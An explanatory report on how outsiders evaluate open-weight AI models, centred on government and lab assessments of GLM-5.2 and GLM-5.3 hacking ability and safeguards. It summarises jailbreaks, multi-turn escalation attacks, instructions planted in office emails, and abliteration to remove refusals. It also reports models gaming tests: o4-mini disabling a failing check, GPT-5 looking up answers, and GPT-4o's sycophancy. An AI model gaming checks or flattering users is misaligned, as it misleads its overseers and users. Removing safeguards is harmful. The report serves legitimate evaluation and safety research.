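# Finding and Fixing Harmful Behaviour in Openly Released AI Models

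## What changes when a model's weights are public

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have all released open-weight language models. People outside the developer can study these models, adapt them and test them for harmful behaviour without permission, so such behaviour is often easier for them to find than in a closed model. It is also often harder for anyone to fix everywhere, because the developer can no longer correct or withdraw copies that other people hold.

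### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model is a very large calculation that turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic, and produces a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The weights are the multipliers in that arithmetic, and training sets their values. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections between a network's nodes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, has 116.8 billion weights in a file of about 61 gibibytes. The file is that small because OpenAI quantised the model, storing most of the weights at 4.25 bits each, where 16 is common. A single graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory can run the model.

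Training sets the weights. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text (trillions of words and word pieces for gpt-oss) and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more likely. The model learns most of what it knows at this stage. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual sequence. The company first trains the model on good answers written by people or other models. It then has the model write its own answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

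An outsider who fine-tunes a downloaded model does the same thing on a smaller scale, with examples of their own choosing. This takes far less computing than the original training. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours of chip time to train gpt-oss-120b, but the finished model can be fine-tuned on a single server, according to OpenAI's release page, *gpt-oss-120b*. Training after the pre-training stage can still change a model substantially. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same pre-trained base as GLM-5.2, and its release page for *GLM-5.3* (2026) credits every improvement to post-training, including a score on tests of software exploitation that more than doubled. Z.ai wrote that this ability had developed faster than it expected. The company has far more money and data than a lone fine-tuner, so its results don't show how much one person could change a model.

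People often call these models "open source", which usually overstates how open they are. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that most developers publish the weights but withhold the training data, and often the training code too. Someone with only the weights can run and alter the model, but cannot rebuild it from scratch or look up which documents it learned unwanted information from.

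### Safeguards inside the model and around it

Developers put safeguards both in the model itself and in the system that runs it. Model-level safeguards are part of the weights. For example, the developer teaches the model during post-training to refuse requests for help with a weapon. System-level safeguards are outside the weights, such as filters that check each request and answer, or staff who watch for misuse and close accounts. ChatGPT is a system that has run several models, including GPT-5.

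System-level safeguards can't be relied on once a model's weights are public. A developer can ship a filter with the weights, but whoever runs the model can leave it off. OpenAI published a model card for gpt-oss instead of its usual system card because other people would be building the systems. It warned businesses that some of them would have to add their own protections to match those in its hosted service.

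Model-level safeguards are released along with the weights, but they consist of the same numbers as everything else the model has learned, so further training can remove them. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and standard tests often missed the damage. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make deliberate removal burdensome.

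### One release, followed outward

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify the model and pass it on. The weights were posted on Hugging Face, the main public host for such files, which was recording 3.6 million downloads of the model a month by late September. This figure doesn't show how many people use the model, because one company's servers may download the same file repeatedly and a single download may serve thousands of customers.

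About seven weeks after the release, Hugging Face also listed derivatives that other people had made and uploaded. There were 54 quantised versions, 62 fine-tuned ones, 21 adapters (small add-on files that change how the model behaves) and two merges, which blend its weights with those of another model. Some derivatives are made from other derivatives. A user called 66ton99 offers a version for Apple computers, repacked from a file that had already been converted once for the desktop program LM Studio. That uploader explains where the file came from, but uploaders don't have to do this. Casper and colleagues warn that long chains of derivatives give any participant a chance to introduce a harmful behaviour, and make it hard to tell who is responsible.

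Many users never hold the weights. They pay an inference provider, a company that runs the model on its own machines. In December 2026, sixteen months after the model's release, the broker OpenRouter listed 19 providers on its page *OpenAI: gpt-oss-120b*, including DeepInfra, CoreWeave and DigitalOcean. OpenRouter sends each request to one of the providers according to price and speed, so two questions from the same customer can go to different companies.

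OpenAI lost control of the weights once someone outside the company had downloaded them. It can still change its own Hugging Face page, and it can ask the host to take down a bad derivative or ask 19 providers to switch to a corrected file. They may well agree. Bengio and colleagues think removal by a host is a real obstacle for casual misusers, but it doesn't affect copies already downloaded or re-uploaded elsewhere. Licence terms are also weak protection. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes that Meta's licence forbade.

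### An update OpenAI could take back

GPT-4o, by comparison, was a closed model that OpenAI ran inside ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 the company finished rolling out an update that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged their impulsive plans. Before launch, the update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. A few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead.

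By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT places before every conversation, and this partly reduced the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The change reached all users, including those who enjoyed the flattery, and they did not have to do anything or even know that there had been a problem.

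Casper and colleagues compare this episode with gpt-oss-120b, whose release OpenAI could not reverse. They credit outside evaluation with spotting the sycophancy, while OpenAI's own account mentions internal signals and user feedback. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4o had an actual flaw to undo, whereas the gpt-oss-120b case concerns what OpenAI could have done if one had turned up. OpenAI cannot edit the system prompt on a stranger's server, so it could not repeat Sunday night's quick fix. It could publish corrected weights, but the makers of those 54 quantised versions would then have to convert the new file, the makers of the 62 fine-tuned versions would have to train again, and each provider would have to swap its copy, while anyone who preferred the old model could keep it.

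### What a tester can find, and who wants it fixed

What would count as a fix depends on what the tester has found.

The most serious finding is a dangerous ability, meaning that the model can do something harmful well enough to matter. Researchers at Anthropic, a rival developer, report that GLM-5.3 can build a complete, working cyberattack without human help (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Training a model to behave better does not remove an ability. A developer has to keep the knowledge out of the weights, train it out, or withhold the weights. Removing the knowledge also makes the model less useful to defenders, who use the same skill to find holes in their own software. Once the weights are public, the remaining option is to help the likely targets defend themselves.

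A weak safeguard is a different problem, in which the model has a protection but it fails. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in between 64% and 100% of their simulated tests. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the previous model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused on ten tasks that had it develop exploits step by step as an agent. The natural remedy is better refusal training or a filter.

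CAISI tested the capabilities of closed American models using versions with their system-level safeguards switched off, and switched the safeguards on when it tested the safeguards themselves. Had they been on during the capability tests, a low score could have meant either that a model was unable to do the task or that it refused.

Another kind of problem is unwanted behaviour, which is something the model does that its users neither asked for nor expect. Examples include GPT-4o's flattery, backdoors (behaviours that stay hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input), and an office assistant obeying instructions that a stranger has planted in an email. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this last kind on GLM-5.2 and none succeeded, though attacks it tailored to the model were more effective. Retraining can fix unwanted behaviour, and a warning and a workaround help until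 a fix is available.

When a developer publishes corrected weights, a user who wants the flaw fixed, such as a hospital or a small software firm, will install the new version if it hears about it and if the change doesn't break anything. Someone who wants to exploit the flaw will keep the old file or strip the repair out of the new one. Unwanted behaviour mostly hurts users who want the fix, so a repair can work, and the hard part is getting it to them. Dangerous abilities matter because of people who want to exploit them, and a repair issued after release does little to stop those people. Outsiders who have to wait for the public weights also start testing late, when copies are already spreading. Hugging Face's record for *GLM-5.3* lists 442,064 downloads.

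Bengio and colleagues note that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove a safeguard, so repairing a weak one, such as a model's refusals, will stop some casual misuse. An inference provider can also apply a filter to customers who use the model without downloading it, but neither measure stops a determined person who has a copy of the weights.

### What outsiders gain, and who they are

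The same loss of control makes independent testing possible. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers, so Z.ai had no say in the test and could not adjust the model during it. The capability tests of the closed models depended on non-public versions without system-level safeguards.

Public weights also let outsiders study a model's internals. A closed service mostly returns text, but a researcher with the weights can read the numbers passing between layers, alter them, and see which changes produce or suppress a behaviour. Casper and colleagues mention DeepSeek's R1 as a release that opened a near-frontier model to this kind of independent safety research.

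Public weights also make results repeatable, because a saved weights file does not change. A second laboratory can run the first one's test on identical weights and, if the scores differ, look for the cause in the set-up. By contrast, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, so someone who tested the model before an update could not count on finding the same model afterwards.

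Bengio and colleagues caution that publishing a model's weights does not guarantee that anyone will look in the right place for harmful behaviour. They add that attackers can use an open model to search for weaknesses that carry over to similar closed models.

The people who do the looking are a mixed group:

- Government institutes include CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, which put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking tasks.
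- Rival laboratories have the staff and the computers, but also a commercial interest: Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3.
- Security firms are quick. Graphistry and Semgrep had both tested GLM-5.2 within nine days of its release, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).
- Academics supply many of the methods and tests; researchers at Carnegie Mellon University wrote the exploit-building benchmark that CAISI used.
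- Volunteers and individual testers publish what they find on their own sites, as Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, did after running open models through ten break-in scenarios.

None of them needs permission any longer, but they may lack the hardware. In *GLM 5.2*, the hobbyist okuvshynov found the model far too slow to run at home and tested it through the inference provider Fireworks instead.

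## Setting up an outside test of a downloaded model

CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, had the hardware to run GLM-5.2 itself, and its assessment is a good example of a complete outside test. Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. (The centre is now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which is also the title of its NIST web page.) This was a black-box evaluation, meaning the testers gave the model inputs and scored its outputs without examining or changing the weights.

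### Deciding what to measure

Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers, through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The guide describes the usual order of work, in which the evaluator first decides why it is testing, then precisely defines the ability in question, and only then picks the tests. "Good at hacking", for example, is too vague because finding an unknown flaw and building an attack on a known one are different skills.

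CAISI tested how capable GLM-5.2 was, how well it resisted attackers who plant instructions in its data, and which dangerous requests it refused. It compared the model with American and Chinese models on all three.

These aims need different set-ups, so CAISI switched the closed models' filters off for the capability tests and on for the safeguard tests. It added no filter to GLM-5.2 for the safeguard tests, to match the set-up of someone running their own copy.

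### Running the right copy

CAISI could test GLM-5.2 with either 16 or 8 bits for each weight. Reducing the number of bits (quantisation) can make a model less accurate, but CAISI chose the 8-bit version because Z.ai seemed to be serving it to customers. CAISI also used Z.ai's recommended settings, including the system prompt, the randomness of word choice, and the maximum amount of reasoning.

Mistakes at this stage can look like weaknesses in the model. If the server puts questions in the wrong format or cuts off long answers, the scores fall even though nothing is wrong with the weights. CAISI therefore repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, and reproduced the results. The tests were GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2026, a mathematics contest for American high-school students.

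The match also suggested that 8-bit storage had done little damage. But both tests use short-answer questions, so they could miss a fault that appears only after a hundred steps of tool use. A normal science score doesn't show that the 8-bit version refuses the same requests as the 16-bit one.

CAISI used neither Z.ai's own paid service, which would have been easier, nor other companies' hosted copies. It warned that tests run on those services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. A hosted service may add a filter or a hidden system prompt, and the company can change either one at any time. A refusal may therefore come from a filter that people who download the model won't have. Testers without enough hardware can still use a provider, but they are then testing that provider's service as it was on that date.

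### What ExploitBench measures

CAISI's most detailed test of hacking ability was *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a public benchmark built from 41 real flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly code in Chrome, Edge and many other products. All the flaws date from 2024 or later and have been patched.

For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable code, a short description and the patch, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The benchmark therefore measures whether the model can work backwards from a published fix to an attack on people who haven't installed it, not whether it can discover new flaws. This is hard for humans too. Google offers $10,000 for the first working attack of this kind on each flaw.

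Many earlier benchmarks counted a crash as a success, although crashing a program is much easier than taking control of it. Lee and Brumley instead divided the work into 16 steps, called capability flags, and grouped them into five tiers. For each tier, the table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which a model earned at least one flag, counting the best of three attempts. Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model that was not public when they tested it, GPT-5.5 is a public OpenAI model, and GLM-5.1 is an earlier model from Z.ai. The sandbox is a fenced-off area of memory meant to contain the damage from an attack.

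| What the model achieved | Flags in tier | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 2 | 41 | 41 | 38 |
| Triggered the flaw, for example with a crash | 3 | 37 | 27 | 13 |
| Gained some control of memory inside the sandbox | 4 | 35 | 13 | 3 |
| Reached memory outside the sandbox | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Took control of the program | 2 | 18 | 1 | 0 |

A grading program checks every flag, so the result doesn't depend on the opinion of a person or another language model. For example, to test whether an attack can read memory outside the sandbox, the program hides a random number there and checks whether the attack returns it. The program repeats this three times with fresh values and awards the flag only if the attack works every time, so a model can't pass by writing down an address that happened to work once.

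Each attempt can last up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley limited turns because a limit on money or time would have penalised models with expensive or slow providers.

CAISI rebuilt the benchmark in Inspect, a testing program from the UK's AISI, and reported the percentage of all available flags that each model earned. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% and Mythos Preview earned 57.2%. If all 16 flags apply to every flaw, these are averages of about 3.4 and 9 flags per flaw. GLM-5.2's average is below the five flags given for running the faulty code and triggering the flaw, but the model may have earned many more flags on a few flaws and none on others.

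### Reading the scores

CAISI ran nine capability benchmarks. The table gives six of them, with scores in per cent. Opus 4.8 is a public Anthropic model.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on V8) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive (285 hacking puzzles) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
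| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.5 ± 0.5 |

The number after each ± sign is the standard error, which indicates how far chance could have moved the score. The true value usually lies within two standard errors of the score, so GLM-5.2's true score on the hacking puzzles is probably between about 34% and 45%. On the science questions, GLM-5.2 scored half a point more than Opus 4.8, which is far too little to rank one above the other. On ExploitBench, it scored almost 17 points less than Opus 4.8, which chance can't explain. The mathematics test is saturated,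 meaning all the models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them.

Standard errors don't cover mistakes in the set-up. They can measure uncertainty about how well a model does on this exact list of tasks, or about how well it would do on other tasks of the same kind. Most readers care about performance on other tasks, which is less certain. In work on 22 models and three benchmarks, NIST researchers describe a statistical method for estimating both that performance and the difficulty of each question.

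CAISI then combined the benchmarks into a single scale with item response theory, a method from exam scoring. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

In CAISI's scoring method, a model succeeds half the time at a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models, and set the scale so that each additional 400 points of ability multiplies a model's odds of success by ten.

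CAISI (2026) had used the same method that spring for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, which scored 800 points to GPT-5.5's 1,260. A lead of 460 points multiplies the odds of success by about 14. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI fitted a separate scale for hacking because a single number can't describe a model that is strong in mathematics and weak at hacking.

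Overall, GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and at hacking it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. UK AISI's own estimate of four to seven months is similar, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at six to ten months through most of 2025. The two institutes later tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found it better than GLM-5.2 at offensive hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

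### What GLM-5.2 refused

CAISI sent its 30 openly malicious hacking requests first without changes and then inside jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. It tried 30 public jailbreaks and used the most effective one for each model. It used other language models to judge whether each answer complied, and a keyword checklist for each question to measure how much relevant detail the answer contained.

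GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests when they included a jailbreak. The jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. CAISI therefore measured detail as well as compliance, since a model can agree to help and then produce nothing useful.

The ten exploit-building tasks that GLM-5.2 never refused came from ExploitBench, and CAISI scored them by counting how many messages a model completed before it refused. The tasks include no statement of malicious purpose, and a security engineer might have good reason to do the same work, so the result isn't clearly a failure of the safeguard. But it does show that a safeguard triggered by malicious wording gives little protection against an attacker who leaves that wording out.

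 It does show that a safeguard keyed to malicious wording gives little protection against an attacker who leaves the wording out.

Results also depend on which requests the tester picks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This matches CAISI's results on ten exploit tasks but not on 30 openly malicious requests, so it is too broad to say either that GLM-5.2 refuses hacking requests or that it never refuses.

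CAISI tested biology with a private set of sensitive questions. GLM-5.2 answered them less often than the other Chinese models, but more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI scored compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a confident wrong answer counted as much as a correct one. The American models also had their filters on, so the comparison is fair for choosing between the products as they come, but it can't show which company trained its model better.

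### Planted instructions

The remaining security test covered agent hijacking, an attack that uses planted instructions. CAISI gave each model ordinary work in a simulated office and planted the attacks in the office's made-up emails, calendar entries and documents. The attacker had four possible goals and three places to hide the instructions.

For each combination of model, goal and hiding place, CAISI used one set of scenarios to pick the strongest of 31 public attacks and another to measure that attack's success. If it had used the same scenarios for both, an attack could have looked strong only because it happened to succeed in them.

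GLM-5.2 resisted all the public attacks. Because a developer can train a model against those, CAISI also used an automated system to generate new attacks for each model and keep the best ones. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test is weaker evidence than the first because it covered only one goal and one place to hide the attack, with five runs.

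### Why prompts alone give a lower bound

CAISI tested every model with its trained-in refusals intact. Someone who has the weights can remove those refusals, for example by abliteration, which edits the model's internal workings to suppress refusing. CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, so misuse may be much easier than its prompt-based tests showed.

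Refusals probably didn't lower GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score, because the model never refused the exploit tasks. But CAISI's capability scores cover only the model that Z.ai released, and an attacker could make it more skilled by fine-tuning it on hacking examples.

### How the set-up changes the score

Small choices in a prompt can affect scores as much as differences between models. For the mathematics tests, CAISI prompted GLM-5.2 with Z.ai's instructions to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without these instructions, its scores were 5 to 10% lower. All the models in CAISI's comparison scored at least 95% on these tests, so a tester who left out the instructions could have placed GLM-5.2 clearly last.

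Giving every model the same prompt is therefore not always fairest. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to score all answers by the same rules, but to let the prompts differ when they want to find the most that each model can do. Testers can also take elicitation too far, by adjusting the prompts until they suit one set of questions and the score no longer predicts performance on anything else.

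Lee and Brumley measured the effect of elicitation on ExploitBench by adding automatic reminders for the model to submit its work if it hadn't done so for 50 turns, to consolidate when three quarters of its turns were gone, and to carry on if it stopped early. With these reminders, GPT-5.5 gained control of memory inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 flaws to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 16 flaws with the reminders and 18 without.

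They also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. GPT-5.5 managed to run code of its choosing only in this set-up, and only on one flaw. Each attempt cost about $10, compared with $51 in the plain set-up. CAISI ran ExploitBench with the reminders on for all models, which makes the comparison consistent. But no single set-up gets the best performance from every model, and a patient attacker can try several.

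CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', and thinks the likely causes are its system prompt, its agent software and its limit on how much text a model may process. Two published scores on the same benchmark may therefore not be comparable.

### Contaminated tests and cheating

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers were in a model's training data. The model may reproduce a memorised solution it could not have worked out. Public benchmarks are the most exposed to this problem. ExploitBench is at some risk because its flaws and patches are public. Lee and Brumley also published transcripts of the public models' attempts, which developers could use to train later models.

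CAISI uses both public and private benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which is public, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The wider gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 on PortBench could be due to contamination of the public test or to the different kind of work involved.

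The choice of benchmarks can make a model look better than it is, even when none of them is contaminated. DeepSeek's own results showed V4 Pro performing as well as American models that were about two months old. CAISI's results showed it performing as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. However, outsiders can't inspect the questions in private tests or repeat the work. NIST has since launched a programme that scores models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

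A model can also find the answer during the test, or pass without doing the task as intended. When CAISI searched its old test records in 2025, it found that GPT-5 had solved three hacking puzzles by looking up solutions online, and OpenAI's o3 had solved one the same way. In another test, GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular flaw to make a server hang. It flooded the server with random data instead, and the grading program counted this as a success. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of 498 software tasks with changes that satisfied the tests but would not have fixed the bugs. In one case, it disabled the failing check.

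Successful cheating was rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. Testers can't detect either from the final scores alone. CAISI used a language model to search the records for cheating, and people confirmed the cases it flagged. CAISI warns that it may have missed some.

### Other tests of open models

CAISI published its first large evaluation of Chinese open models in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and ran DeepSeek's weights itself, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow planted instructions. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

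The capability scores are more mixed than the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested when he said that the evaluation showed "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". In a table CAISI published that December, GPT-5 solved 73.5% of the puzzles on the hacking benchmark Cybench, and DeepSeek V3.1 solved 40%. But much of the American lead was that of closed models over open ones. DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss, the American open-weight model in the comparison, on six of the eight benchmarks and lost only on the two hacking ones.

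CAISI's refusal tests sent one request at a time, but a real attacker can keep talking. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models for the technology company Cisco. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts, then had an attacking model hold conversations with it that averaged five to ten turns, adjusting its approach to each reply. The attacking model had 96 harmful goals and five tactics, such as starting with innocent questions and escalating, or splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces.

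Attacks using a single prompt succeeded 13% of the time on average, and those using a conversation succeeded 64% of the time. The success rate rose from 22% to 93% for Mistral Large-2, and from 6% to 40% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the smaller version of gpt-oss-120b. Google's Gemma-3-1B-IT had the lowest rate in conversation, at 26%. Chang and colleagues attribute this to Google's attention to safety. Another possible reason is that the model has only about a billion weights, so it may sometimes have been unable to do what the attacker wanted.

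The exact percentages are uncertain. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model then more than two years old, both played the attacker and judged whether the attack had worked. A better attacker might have succeeded more often, while a weak judge makes errors in both directions, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. They report 499 conversations across all the models, or only about 62 for each if split evenly. Cisco also sells the kind of protection they recommend. Still, for most of the models, the attack success rate was much higher in conversations than with single prompts, and the judge would have had to make a great many errors to produce that difference.

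A jailbreak test's results depend on the prompts as well as the model. In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek R1, and all 50 worked, as Fortune (2025) reported. Chang and colleagues' single prompts worked on the later DeepSeek v3.1 18% of the time. The two tests used different models and different prompts, so the figures don't show that DeepSeek's safeguards improved.

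Chinese institutions test these models too. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, published risk grades for 15 models in July 2025. Two were from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen series and four from Z.ai's GLM series. Jeff Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, reports in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) that CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

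CAICT left most of the reported results anonymous, so a company using a particular Qwen model may be unable to find out that model's grade. For the 2026 round, CAICT invited developers to register their models for testing in June and July, and was to issue certificates and publish results afterward. It could test open-weight models without the developers' permission, but Ding notes that it works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part.

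CAICT also looked at the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which a test of final answers would miss. In a joint test with the Chinese company Ant Group, it found sensitive content in 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning. Its report also describes a finding by Peking University researchers that a harmless question about the distance between two paths in a tree could make R1 reason endlessly.

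## Comparing several evaluators' results on one model, GLM-5.3

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 came from one team using one set-up. Several organisations tested Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Z.ai announced it on 14 August 2026 and released the weights about two weeks later. CAISI published an assessment of its hacking ability on 17 September, and Anthropic followed on 29 September. The security firm Irregular reported its results in late October, and Japan's AI Safety Institute, which is separate from the UK's AISI, followed on 30 October.

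Z.ai, CAISI, Anthropic and the Japanese institute all used ExploitBench, a benchmark built from 41 patched flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, so their results can be compared fairly directly. Irregular used its own tests.

### Z.ai's own scores

In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known security flaws. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 83.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 83.6%. Z.ai calls its result state of the art on its release page, *GLM-5.3*. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks and Z.ai ran each one once, so the standard error of the gap between two such scores is about 1.3 points. GLM-5.3's 0.7-point lead over Fable 5 is therefore too small to show that it is better. Its 7.3-point lead over GLM-5.2, which scored 77.2%, is too large to be explained by this error.

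When the task is to build an attack, the best closed models are well ahead of GLM-5.3. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 such tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 130 within six hours, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2 and 293 for the best closed model. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, GLM-5.2 24.4% and the best closed model 78%.

Z.ai ran these tests in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and blocked nearly all of the web so that the model couldn't look up answers. It based the ExploitGym time limit on each model's usual writing speed, which it put at 115 word pieces a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. This favoured Z.ai's own model, which could write almost three times as much as Kimi K3 before time ran out. GLM-5.3's lead over Kimi K3 (130 tasks to 70) is therefore partly due to its speed.

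Z.ai said that GLM-5.3's hacking ability had developed faster than expected, but it can't have been a complete surprise. The company had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### A score that rose from 0.61 to 8.34

Japan's institute nearly reported the opposite result. On 2 October it had published a note on GLM-5.2 and two Anthropic models, concluding that the ability to build advanced attacks had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It then gave GLM-5.3 the same test, with one attempt at each flaw. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, against 2.80 for GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

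The institute found in its logs that GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 flaws, so anything it had built for them received no credit. The logs also contained the model's reasoning for only 6.4% of the exchanges. The institute then changed three settings in the software that passes messages to the model, so that the software sent the model's earlier reasoning back with each new message, kept newly received reasoning in the context, and explicitly switched on the reasoning mode.

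With these settings, GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 points, while GLM-5.2 rose only to 3.37. Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which the institute included for comparison, scored 5.22. Because the institute changed all three settings together, it can't tell which mattered.

A tester who stopped after the first run would have reported that Z.ai's new model was much worse than its old one. That result was odd enough to make the institute suspicious. A fault that lowered the score by two points instead of nearly eight might have gone unnoticed, and the best way to catch one that small is to compare the score with another team's on the same test.

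GLM-5.3 has three such scores. CAISI's figure for GLM-5.2 in the table comes from a joint test with UK AISI, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Tester | GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench | GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench | Attempts at each flaw by GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 54.4% | 24.4% | Three, pooling everything they achieved |
| CAISI | about 61% | 24% | Three, keeping the best |
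| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 52.1% | 21.0% | One |

In all three rows, GLM-5.3 scores more than twice as high as GLM-5.2. CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 is higher than Z.ai's, even though Z.ai's pooled scoring is more generous because it credits a step reached in any of the three attempts. So Z.ai doesn't seem to have exaggerated. CAISI used automatic reminders when it tested GLM-5.2, and if it used them again for GLM-5.3, they may explain some of the difference between its figure and Z.ai's.

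CAISI's 61% for GLM-5.3 does not establish that the model is better at hacking than Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which CAISI scored at 57.2% in July. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's July report and 24% in the joint test, so the scoring or the set-up differed between them. A similar difference could account for GLM-5.3's four-point lead.

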